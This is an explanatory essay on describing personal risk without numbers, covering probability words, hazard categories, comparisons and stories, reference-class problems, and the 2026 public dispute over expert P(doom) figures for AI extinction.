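# Describing Personal Risk from Technology Without Probabilities: Words, Categories, Comparisons and Stories

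## What it means to describe a risk to one person without a number

Risk communication is the exchange of information about possible harm. Doctors do it before an operation, manufacturers do it on packaging, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) do it in interviews and on social media. Some of this information is numerical, such as 1 in 1,000, 10%, or a range with a best estimate, but much of it is not. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease* (Caton, Aird and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of leaflets about living kidney donation, 35% of which described the risk in words.

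Someone who asks "how dangerous is this to me?" may hear a word such as "unlikely", a label such as "possibly carcinogenic", a comparison with something familiar, or a story about what happened to someone else. A listener needs four terms to judge such an answer.

### Hazard, probability, credence and expected value

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. The OPSS risk lexicon (2021), a glossary from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards, treats risk as a function of the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. A drum of petrol is the same hazard in a locked shed as it is beside a welder, but the risk is much higher beside the welder. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, acknowledges that everyday English blurs the distinction between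 the two words. The regulator keeps them separate because it usually makes sense to consider the circumstances in which people encounter a hazard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five senses of "risk" that are common in technical work, two of which involve no quantity. In these two senses, a risk is either an unwanted event, as in "lung cancer is a risk for smokers", or the cause of one, as in "smoking is a risk".

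A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, that expresses how likely something is. It often comes from counting cases in a group, called the reference class, and a probability of this kind means little until the listener knows which group was counted. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for writers of patient decision aids, prefers "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" to "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because the second version does not identify the people it covers.

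A precise number can still confuse people. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) recounts a survey that asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant to them. Several in New York and Berlin thought that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain. People in Amsterdam tended to think the figure measured how much rain would fall. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10.

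A credence is a probability that expresses one person's degree of belief, whether or not it is based on data or a model. Dawid explains that, on the standard view, it describes the odds at which that person would bet. President Obama gave a credence when he said, days after the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, that it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there. Two forecasters can hold different credences about rain tomorrow even if neither has miscounted anything. But *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive probabilities are a poor match for how often they are actually right, and tend to be overconfident.

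Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its value. Suppose a person faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $50,000 and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is 0.001 × $50,000 + 0.999 × $0 = $50. By this measure, the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of $50, so full insurance is worth buying at $40 but not at $60. Someone whom the loss would ruin may well pay the $60 anyway. One can explain that choice by treating ruin as worse than its dollar amount, or by saying that the person did not decide by expected value.

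In safety analysis the "value" is often a number of deaths, and some analysts hold that the product of probability and severity is the only correct meaning of "risk". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites linguistic evidence that the technical definitions have had virtually no effect on how non-specialists use the word. An engineer who calls a risk small may have multiplied its probability by its severity, while the listener probably hears only that the harm is unlikely, or not very bad.

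### Four devices that replace the number

The nearest substitute for a number is a probability word or phrase, such as "likely", "rare" or "a small chance". A doctor might say, for example, that a serious reaction to a drug is rare. Some institutions arrange these words in a fixed order. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) used a seven-step scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to test whether AI language models can turn probabilities into words.

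A category places a substance, product or patient in a class, and a warning labels it with that class, such as "possibly carcinogenic", "high-risk patient" or "not suitable for children under three". Some categories grade the chance of harm and others only identify a hazard, a difference listeners easily miss. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top group in 2015, the classification was based on whether the meat can cause cancer, not on how much it raises anyone's chance of getting it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues blame the widespread alarm that followed largely on the failure to make this clear.

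A comparison describes a risk through a case that the listener already has feelings about. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. Saying only that building advanced AI is like boarding a plane that may crash would keep most of the force without giving a figure.

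Stories describe one course of events. A road safety campaign might use the story of a driver who crashed while texting. A scenario is a story about something that has not happened yet. *Narrative visualizations* reports that anecdotes can persuade better than statistics, especially when the threat is serious, but a communicator who relies on them alone can avoid the data.

A person deciding whether to accept a risk would want to know the chance of harm, how bad the harm would be, what benefit they would give up by avoiding the risk, and what they would face instead. Someone who refuses a drug because it can cause a rare reaction, for example, still has the disease. Words, categories, comparisons and stories convey some parts of this information better than others.

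| Device and example | Chance | Size of the harm | Benefit forgone | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability word: "a serious reaction is rare" | Rough | Only if the sentence names it | Missing | Missing |
| Category or warning: "possibly carcinogenic" | Often missing | The kind of harm, seldom the amount | Missing | Missing, unless an instruction comes with it |
| Comparison: "like boarding a plane that may crash" | Borrowed from the familiar case | Borrowed from the familiar case | Usually missing | At most implied (stay off the plane) |
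| Story: a driver who crashed while texting | Missing | Vivid, for one case | Usually missing | Missing, unless a second story covers it |

A speaker describing a risk can also include the benefit of taking it and the alternative. Häggström (2025) describes a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the passenger, who has two close family members in the car, whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone. The listener knows the chance, the harm, the benefit and the alternative, which is to wait, and declines without doing any arithmetic. The choice is easy largely because the benefit is so small. If a passenger would die without reaching a hospital, the same 1% would look quite different, so a comparison that includes a benefit is only as good as the match between that benefit and the real one.

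Stories can also compare an option with its alternative. In the "best-case/worst-case" method that Caton and colleagues describe, a clinician draws two treatment options and narrates the best, worst and most likely course of each. Their review found seven strategies for communicating risk to kidney patients, most of them ways to arrange or display numbers. Fewer than 30% of the primary studies measured any strategy's effect on patients, so much of the advice in that field rests on what clinicians think works.

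### A risk to some people and a risk to everyone

The Boeing comparison also hides a difference between a passenger, who can get off, and a reader of the news about AI, who cannot.

Bad health advice from a chatbot puts some users at risk. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested the company's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of true emergencies. That figure is a rate among emergencies in written test cases, not a user's chance of harm, because a real user comes to harm only if they are seriously ill, receive the wrong advice and follow it.

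For a risk of this kind, "my risk" means how often the harm happens to people like me, but it is hard to decide who counts as "like me". Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that every person belongs to many groups, each with its own level of risk, and that valid prediction methods can give very different figures for the same individual. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from his failure rate in other exams or from other students' failure rate in statistics. Both are defensible, and they will usually differ.

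The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the figure to a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Dawid asks whether Jolie was right to treat this maximum for a group as an estimate of her own risk, and finds no fully satisfactory way to infer an individual's risk from group figures.

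Everyone would share the risk of extinction caused by AI, so the problem of choosing which group to place a person in largely disappears. A product with a million users might kill 1 user in 1,000, so that about 1,000 people die, or it might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of them. Each user's chance of death and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but in the second either everybody dies or nobody does. Careful users are then no safer than the rest, and nobody can learn the rate by watching the first few thousand users. One person's risk is the probability of the event, reduced slightly by the chance of dying of something else first, which depends on age. Because there are no past extinctions of this kind to count, any figure a speaker offers, such as the estimate of over 10% within a decade that caused a dispute in September 2026, is a credence.

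The losses also differ, even for one person thinking only of their own life and attachments. A user who dies in the first version can expect their children and friends to outlive them. HSE makes a related distinction by requiring regulators to address both the risk to individuals and the "societal concerns" a hazard raises.

The risks differ even more in what an individual can change. The chatbot user can consult a doctor, give the tool fuller information, or treat chest pain as an emergency regardless of the chatbot's answer. The risk also depends on the user's skill, and OPB notes that many laypeople do not know how to use these tools effectively. Giving up chatbots does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, recounts that a friend, an arts reporter, asked what to do about the impending apocalypse.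 The suggestions in circulation were to call legislators and to urge more people who work in AI to speak out. Either might lower the probability if very many people did it, but one person's contribution is tiny. The choices that person still controls are mostly private, such as how to save, what to study, and how much to worry.

Plenty of risks fall in between. A flood strikes a whole valley at once, yet a household can insure itself or move uphill.

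### Telling someone and deciding for oneself

Describing a risk to a person is separate from working out how that person should decide. OPSS makes this separation for regulators. Risk assessment establishes the level of risk, and risk evaluation combines the result with policy considerations to guide action. HSE admits that assessing risks and managing them are often hard to separate in practice. It is easier when the risk is to an individual, because usually one person describes the risk and another decides what to do about it.

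A speaker can have a probability in mind and express it in words. Caton and colleagues describe clinicians who presented the risk of needing dialysis after a heart procedure as "high, medium or low". The clinicians thought this made the information less dense, but the researchers did not examine whether patients preferred it. A listener can also turn a word back into a number, for example by guessing that "rare" means 1 in 1,000 and using that figure in a calculation.

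People who are given a number can also decide without it. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions* applies a psychological account called fuzzy-trace theory to influenza vaccines. According to the theory, people remember both the exact figure and a "gist", such as "the risk is essentially none and the benefit is high". They base their decision on the gist, so a person who has forgotten the percentage, or never trusted it, can still act on the gist.

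Even an accurate figure does not settle what to do. In *Cancer Genetic Counselor Information Needs for Risk Communication*, a counsellor recalls two women newly diagnosed with breast cancer, each with about a 25% risk of developing another. One, whose doctors had advised a mastectomy, wanted genetic testing first, hoping for a result low enough to justify keeping her breast. The other, whose doctors had advised a lumpectomy and radiation, chose to have both breasts removed. The counsellor attributed the difference to the first woman's concern about body image and the second's fear of another cancer. The women may both have taken the 25% into account, since people who weigh the same probability by different values can reach different decisions. Their choices alone do not show whether either of them did.

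Explaining risks better can leave people's decisions unchanged. Caton and colleagues report a randomised trial in 470 patients of iChoose Kidney, a decision aid that shows patients their mortality risks under different treatments. Those who used it learned more about the risks than those who received standard education, but the two groups did not differ significantly in which treatment they preferred or how conflicted they felt about choosing.

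## Whether there is a number to give

### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

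Researchers had exchanged such figures for years under the name P(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put his at 10% to 20%. Axios explains that inside a lab, a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside increasingly heard it as a safety alarm. This is a journalist's reading of the reaction, not a survey result. The two meanings overlap, since anyone who sincerely believes the probability is 10% has good reason to be alarmed, but an outsider could easily misunderstand where the 10% came from.

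The figure changed as people repeated it. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline about six years earlier. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's sentence correctly and then made the same change a few lines later. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

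People sometimes repeat a percentage but change the event it refers to. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the same 25% as a chance of human extinction. P(doom) has no fixed definition that would prevent this. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists possible meanings, including death by AI within 5 to 10 years, death by AI within 80 to 200 years, and death soon after someone builds superintelligence. A commenter there imagines two people who both expect AI to take power away from humanity. One counts that as doom and says 90%, while the other does not and says 5%.

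### What an expert's number implies

Several critics objected less to Hubinger's warning than to the percentage in it. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that a researcher at an AI lab sounds like an expert to most people. When experts state a probability in their own field, listeners assume it came from a well-understood procedure, because most of the probabilities they read do, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser really believed the figure.

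Gold (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. Nobody who estimates the chance of extinction by AI has comparable evidence. Gold accepts that credences are useful for comparing and updating beliefs, but thinks it irresponsible to announce one to the public without evidence. Gold also criticizes the estimate because Hubinger is young, which seems a weaker point. A researcher with forty years' experience would have no past cases to study either, and Hinton, who has that experience, told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

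A related fault is false precision, stating a figure more exactly than one's knowledge allows. A figure of 16% is falsely precise if the person giving it could not defend it against 10% or 25%. "More than 10%" is hardly falsely precise, because it is a round number and only a lower limit. The better objection to Hubinger's figure, expressed in Shendruk's phrase "a hunch with a percent sign", is that a reader of the post could mistake a judgement for a measurement. The post did include the words "I personally think", but they are easy to overlook beside a job title.

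### When there is no group to count

One person belongs to many reference classes, and the risk can differ between them. Suppose a woman of 60 with diabetes asks how likely she is to get an infection after a knee operation. In this invented example, infections follow 1% of all knee operations, 2% of those on people with diabetes, and 0.5% of those her surgeon performs.

Counting only patients who share more of her characteristics gives a group that resembles her more closely, but it also leaves fewer patients on whom to base an estimate, and no rule determines how narrow the group should be. Her surgeon may have operated on just 12 diabetic women of her age, none of whom got an infection. That would not mean her risk is zero, because even if the true rate for such women were 22%, a run of 12 without an infection would happen about one time in 20.

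Her doctor can still say something useful, because the risk is 2% or less in all the large groups. Insurers can also work with imprecise estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that an estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the past data used, which is accurate enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to estimate. No country had ever left the euro when forecasters considered in 2015 whether Greece would, but they could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

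People have proposed the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it. They concede that the problem is one of degree, since no event has one correct reference class. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that extrapolating from the deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply to current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

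A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids big enough to end civilisation will hit, even though no such impact has been recorded, by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts, because they know how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and future AI systems will behave.

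### Trusting the forecaster instead

Well-informed people disagree enormously about the risk, so a listener without cases or a theory can't easily settle the matter by trusting someone who has been right before. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters were close to zero.

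It is hard to tell from track records who is right about such small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The first is clearly better, but their forecasts differ on only about 1 event in 100, and then by very little. Under the usual scoring rules, it would take on the order of a hundred million or a trillion forecasts, depending on the rule, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score. So a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to show it from the scores.

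Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept. If it bans companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it must explain the ban to those who lose by it, and a forecaster's unexplained judgement is not enough. The problem gets worse if officials multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths gives an expected death toll so large that it could appear to justify halting AI development, and the whole case would then depend on an estimate nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good across the whole range of estimates, including one near zero, and reject restrictions on AI development.

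One reader commented beneath the essay that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that a policy should also be worth having if the risk is high. This seems right, and it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice but not their criticism of the numbers. Their argument is about public power, and they say explicitly that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A person wondering whether to pay into a pension, as the Irish Times column asks, restricts nobody's freedom and doesn't have to justify the decision to anyone.

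Even a correct forecast may not help a private decision maker. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) retells a story about a major mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate and the company would still have prepared for the wrong future. Similarly, a person told "10%" does not learn what the danger would look like as it approached, or whether they could do anything about it.

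People also disagree about what a given number means. Lina Khan, when chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited her P(doom) of 15% as a sign of techno-optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's figure would be about a thousand times lower. They also think experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

### Why a credence does not need a frequency

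It can still be reasonable to have a probability for something that has never happened. People routinely expect some unique events more strongly than others. The next election has never happened before, but it would be odd to refuse to call one candidate the favourite for that reason. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended probabilities for unique events at length. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him in principle, but they object that estimates of extinction in particular are unreliable and lack justification.

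We can also check credences about unique events, as long as there are many of them. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about 70 of them should happen, even if the events are of different kinds.

Vague words make this kind of checking impossible. Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, noticed that experts were rarely held to account because they made predictions such as that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis". That prediction has no deadline and no definition of a crisis. Vague words can also mislead decision-makers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

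Many alleged faults of explicit probabilities are also faults of judging without them. Michael Aird went through seven in *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* (2020), a forum post published under the name MichaelA:

- Working out probabilities takes time, which is hardly worth it when choosing headphones.
- A calculation can leave out things a person knows but cannot put into words. Aird cites a fire lieutenant who felt uneasy and ordered a crew out of a house moments before the floor collapsed. It later emerged that the room had been too hot and too quiet, because the fire was in the basement beneath them. A formula based on heat and building quality would have omitted the quiet.
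- A number can make people overconfident in their estimate.
- An overconfident person may also underrate the value of finding out more.
- Whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value they have overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.
- Other people may anchor on a published number, meaning that they stay too close to it.
- A number can damage its author's reputation among people who think it unscientific.

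Aird suspects that overconfidence and neglect of further information may be worse without numbers. People who use a probability can give a wide range around it, test how much the answer depends on each assumption, and calculate the value of learning more, none of which they can do with only a strong feeling. Confidence in a feeling is also a poor guide to whether it is right. The optimizer's curse affects informal choices too. Aird is judging what seems likely, not reporting a measurement, and says the effect on overconfidence could go either way.

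Anchoring and reputation are mainly reasons not to publish a number, and Aird expects anchoring to be worse with numbers than without. The post quotes Jason Schukraft, who researches invertebrate sentience and did not want to publish probabilities because readers would remember little else. Schukraft still thought researchers in the field should regularly record their own estimates in private. The same division between private and published estimates would fit AI. Hubinger could reasonably hold a credence of more than 10% and use it to choose what to work on, while doubting whether it belonged in a short post to millions of strangers.

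### What rounding a forecast costs

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much information forecasters lose when they replace numbers with coarser expressions. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions concerned events such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a given date. Few of the questions suited statistical modelling, so most of the forecasts were credences.

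The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance that a president will fall scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not. The researchers then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of the range a verbal expression would cover and recalculated the scores. With three levels of confidence, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. The table gives the average increase in error, with the median in brackets.

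| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven phrases US intelligence analysts are told to use | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two ranges, as in "we judge that it will happen" or that it will not | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Friedman and colleagues correctly conclude that vague language consistently sacrifices accuracy, but for most forecasters a scale of seven well-defined phrases reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The percentage losses for superforecasters were very large partly because their errors were so small to begin with. However, the method understates the loss from using words, because it assumes that everyone reads a phrase as the exact middle of its official range, and Kennedy, for example, did not read "a fair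 chance" as 30%.

An hour's training in probability and working in a team predicted who benefited from precision, but numeracy and education did not. This is good evidence that a probability can be informative even when it isn't based on a frequency.

It is much weaker evidence about extinction. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and the study included no questions that took many years to settle. The results were also mixed for small probabilities. When the researchers rounded forecasts between 0% and 14%, superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy, but the median error for forecasters as a whole fell by 0.5%. Hubinger's 10%, the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% all lie within that range. Rounding would turn each of them into about 7% and erase the disagreement, but the tournament results cannot show which of the three is most accurate.

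Good forecasters also seem to lose part of their advantage when the subject is AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example from the summer of 2026, when leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Underestimating progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating danger, but it is a reason not to prefer the superforecasters' low risk estimates just because they have a good record in geopolitics.

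### Starting from smaller harms

Asking the same forecasters about lesser harms can make their estimates of catastrophe more accountable, because their forecasts of lesser harms can be checked within a few years. Harford's example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard that collects weekly forecasts from leading AI models. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives probabilities with a short rationale. The questions range from incidents that do limited damage to a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Harford notes that people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones.

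On September 10, 2026, the median forecast from four AI models was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe of that size by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by the end of 2050. Harford gives the 2050 figure as under 5%, perhaps because the forecasts change from week to week. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the forecast from the institute's panel of human experts that spring was 2%. All of these figures are credences. AI models have matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of ordinary questions, but they have no more past cases of such a catastrophe to work from than people do.

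The answer depends heavily on the size of the harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 18 AI risks if developers and governments take no further precautions. Those chances are far higher than 0.47%, but "catastrophic" there could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of privacy or democratic norms.

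Forecasts of smaller harms will show whether a forecaster is generally too alarmed or too calm about AI. That record helps in judging their forecast of extinction if large harms have the same causes as small ones, as with asteroids, which obey the same physics at every size. Smaller events are informative if an AI catastrophe would be a bigger version of the accidents and attacks people already record, but they may reveal very little if it would come from a kind of system that does not exist yet, as titotal argues about deaths from current AI.

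### What to say instead of a bare number

Valentine considers four things a researcher with a credence of 20% could say to the public, and is not enthusiastic about any of them.

The researcher could explain that there are no good models and that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, but that if forced to give a number, they would say 20%. This answer is accurate, but it is rarely quoted in full. Hubinger's post was far shorter, and a headline still left out his "I personally think" and his ten-year limit.

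Another option is to replace the number with words, such as "a small but serious chance". Valentine thinks this is fine when precision does not matter much, but the listener has to guess whether "small" means 1% or 20%. Gold would accept that loss of precision and have researchers explain how things could go wrong, which gives people something to examine other than the speaker's reputation. *Stop talking about p(doom)* also recommends plain sentences such as "It's risky" for a general audience.

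A researcher could also quote a survey's median answer with its margin of error. This is accurate, but it doesn't answer someone who asked what the researcher personally thinks. The researcher must also choose which survey to quote, and in the 2022 tournament the median differed about eightfold between AI experts and superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' opinions.

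Finally, the researcher could say that the uncertainty is too deep to give a figure, but that the risk is "way, way too high". Valentine says that this conveys hardly anything. That seems too harsh in the case of a voter, who does learn from the answer that the problem should come before others. The answer is much less useful to someone deciding about a pension, for whom it matters whether "too high" means 1% or 50%.

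Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides certainly have no star, so a star remains possible to the degree 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much you do not know, which the single figure of 1/3 leaves out.

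The same can happen with P(doom). Lohn describes two experts who both say 25%. The first assigns a weight of 0.25 to the evidence for catastrophe, 0.75 to the evidence against it, and nothing to ignorance. The second assigns only 0.001 for and 0.003 against, and leaves 0.996 to ignorance. Both arrive at 25% because their weights for and against are in the same 1:3 ratio. These weights are as subjective as the probability they replace, and asking for them to three decimal places would bring back false precision. But either expert could answer the two questions in words. The first would say there is good evidence on both sides, most of it pointing to safety, and the second would say there is almost no evidence either way.

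## Probability words

Either of Lohn's two experts could answer in words, but the answer helps only if the listener understands the words roughly as the expert meant them. Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured how people understand words such as "rare", "unlikely" and "possible", and much of that work concerns medicine.

When someone describes a risk with a probability word, the speaker turns their idea of the risk into a word, and the listener turns that word into a rough likelihood. Both steps lose information, usually without either person noticing. The listener's estimate also depends on how common they already think the harm is, how bad it would be, and whether the speaker sounds worried.

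### From a belief to a word

In *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks*, Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022) asked 49 trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons in and around London how they tell patients about the risks of an operation. Most (57%) said they mainly used words, and 35% said they mainly used numbers. They listed 84 different expressions, 56 of which appeared on only one list. The most common, "rare", appeared on 33.

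In a later study, the researchers asked 94 members of the public to put probabilities into words, as the surgeons had done. Each person supplied a word or phrase for ten probabilities, from 0.01% to 60%. Only 14 people used a different expression for each one. Eighteen people wrote "unlikely" for a 10% chance, and 17 wrote it for 0.1%, a risk a hundred times smaller, so a listener who hears only "unlikely" cannot tell which of the two the speaker means. For a 20% chance, "likely" was as common as "unlikely".

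Politeness also affects which words people choose. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which polite speakers generally conveyed lower risks than less polite ones. A gentle doctor may therefore make the same risk sound lower than a blunt one would.

### From the word to a likelihood

Andreadis and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of how people without medical training understand probability words in health settings. In 24 of them, participants put a number on each word. The table shows their answers next to the meanings the European Commission set in 1998 for medicine package leaflets.

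| Word | Average reading, all studies pooled | Averages in separate samples | Individual answers | Official EU meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% | 0.01–0.1% |
| Uncommon | 18% | 13–23% | 0–90% | 0.1–1% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% | None |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% | 1–10% |
| Very common | 60% | 39–72% | 5–100% | Over 10% |

On average, readers take "rare" to mean a probability a hundred times the top of its official range. Their estimates for "common" and "very common" are almost the same, so they miss a distinction the Commission meant them to see. Individual estimates also overlap so much that one person may give a "rare" side effect a higher probability than another gives a "common" one.

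The meaning of a probability word varies more between people than within one person's usage. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that a given person tends to mean about the same thing by "likely" each time, although some studies dispute this. Misunderstandings may persist because each person's own usage seems stable to them, so nothing prompts them to ask what the other person means. Harris and colleagues call this the "illusion of communication".

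When Harris and colleagues asked 44 of the trainee surgeons and 60 laypeople to interpret the ten most popular words, the laypeople gave higher estimates for every word. They also gave "unlikely" a wider range, typically 10 percentage points compared with the surgeons' 3. A surgeon may therefore consider "unlikely" quite precise when the patient does not.

People assign a slightly lower probability to the same word when the event is severe. In the pooled results, they put a "rare" mild side effect at 14% and a "rare" severe one at 10%, and a "common" mild one at 50% and a "common" severe one at 43%. Perhaps they assumed that severe reactions are less frequent anyway. Politeness could have the opposite effect, since a patient who suspects the doctor of softening bad news will take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability. Only three studies contributed to each of these averages, and the differences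 are small compared with the disagreement between individuals.

### How much words inflate side effects

Few people put a number on "rare" unless a researcher asks them to, so being asked could be part of why their estimates are too high. Randomised trials are a fairer test because one group gets the word, the other gets the number, and both estimate the risk.

*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its chance at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%.

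Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomised trials that compared words with numbers for describing the risk of side effects. Compared with numbers, the words raised people's estimates of the risk by about 35 percentage points for "common" side effects, 32 for "very common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". People given numbers were often inaccurate too. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of those who had read the correct figure gave it as their estimate. The reviewers suggest that some people have trouble with numbers and that others think they are more at risk than average.

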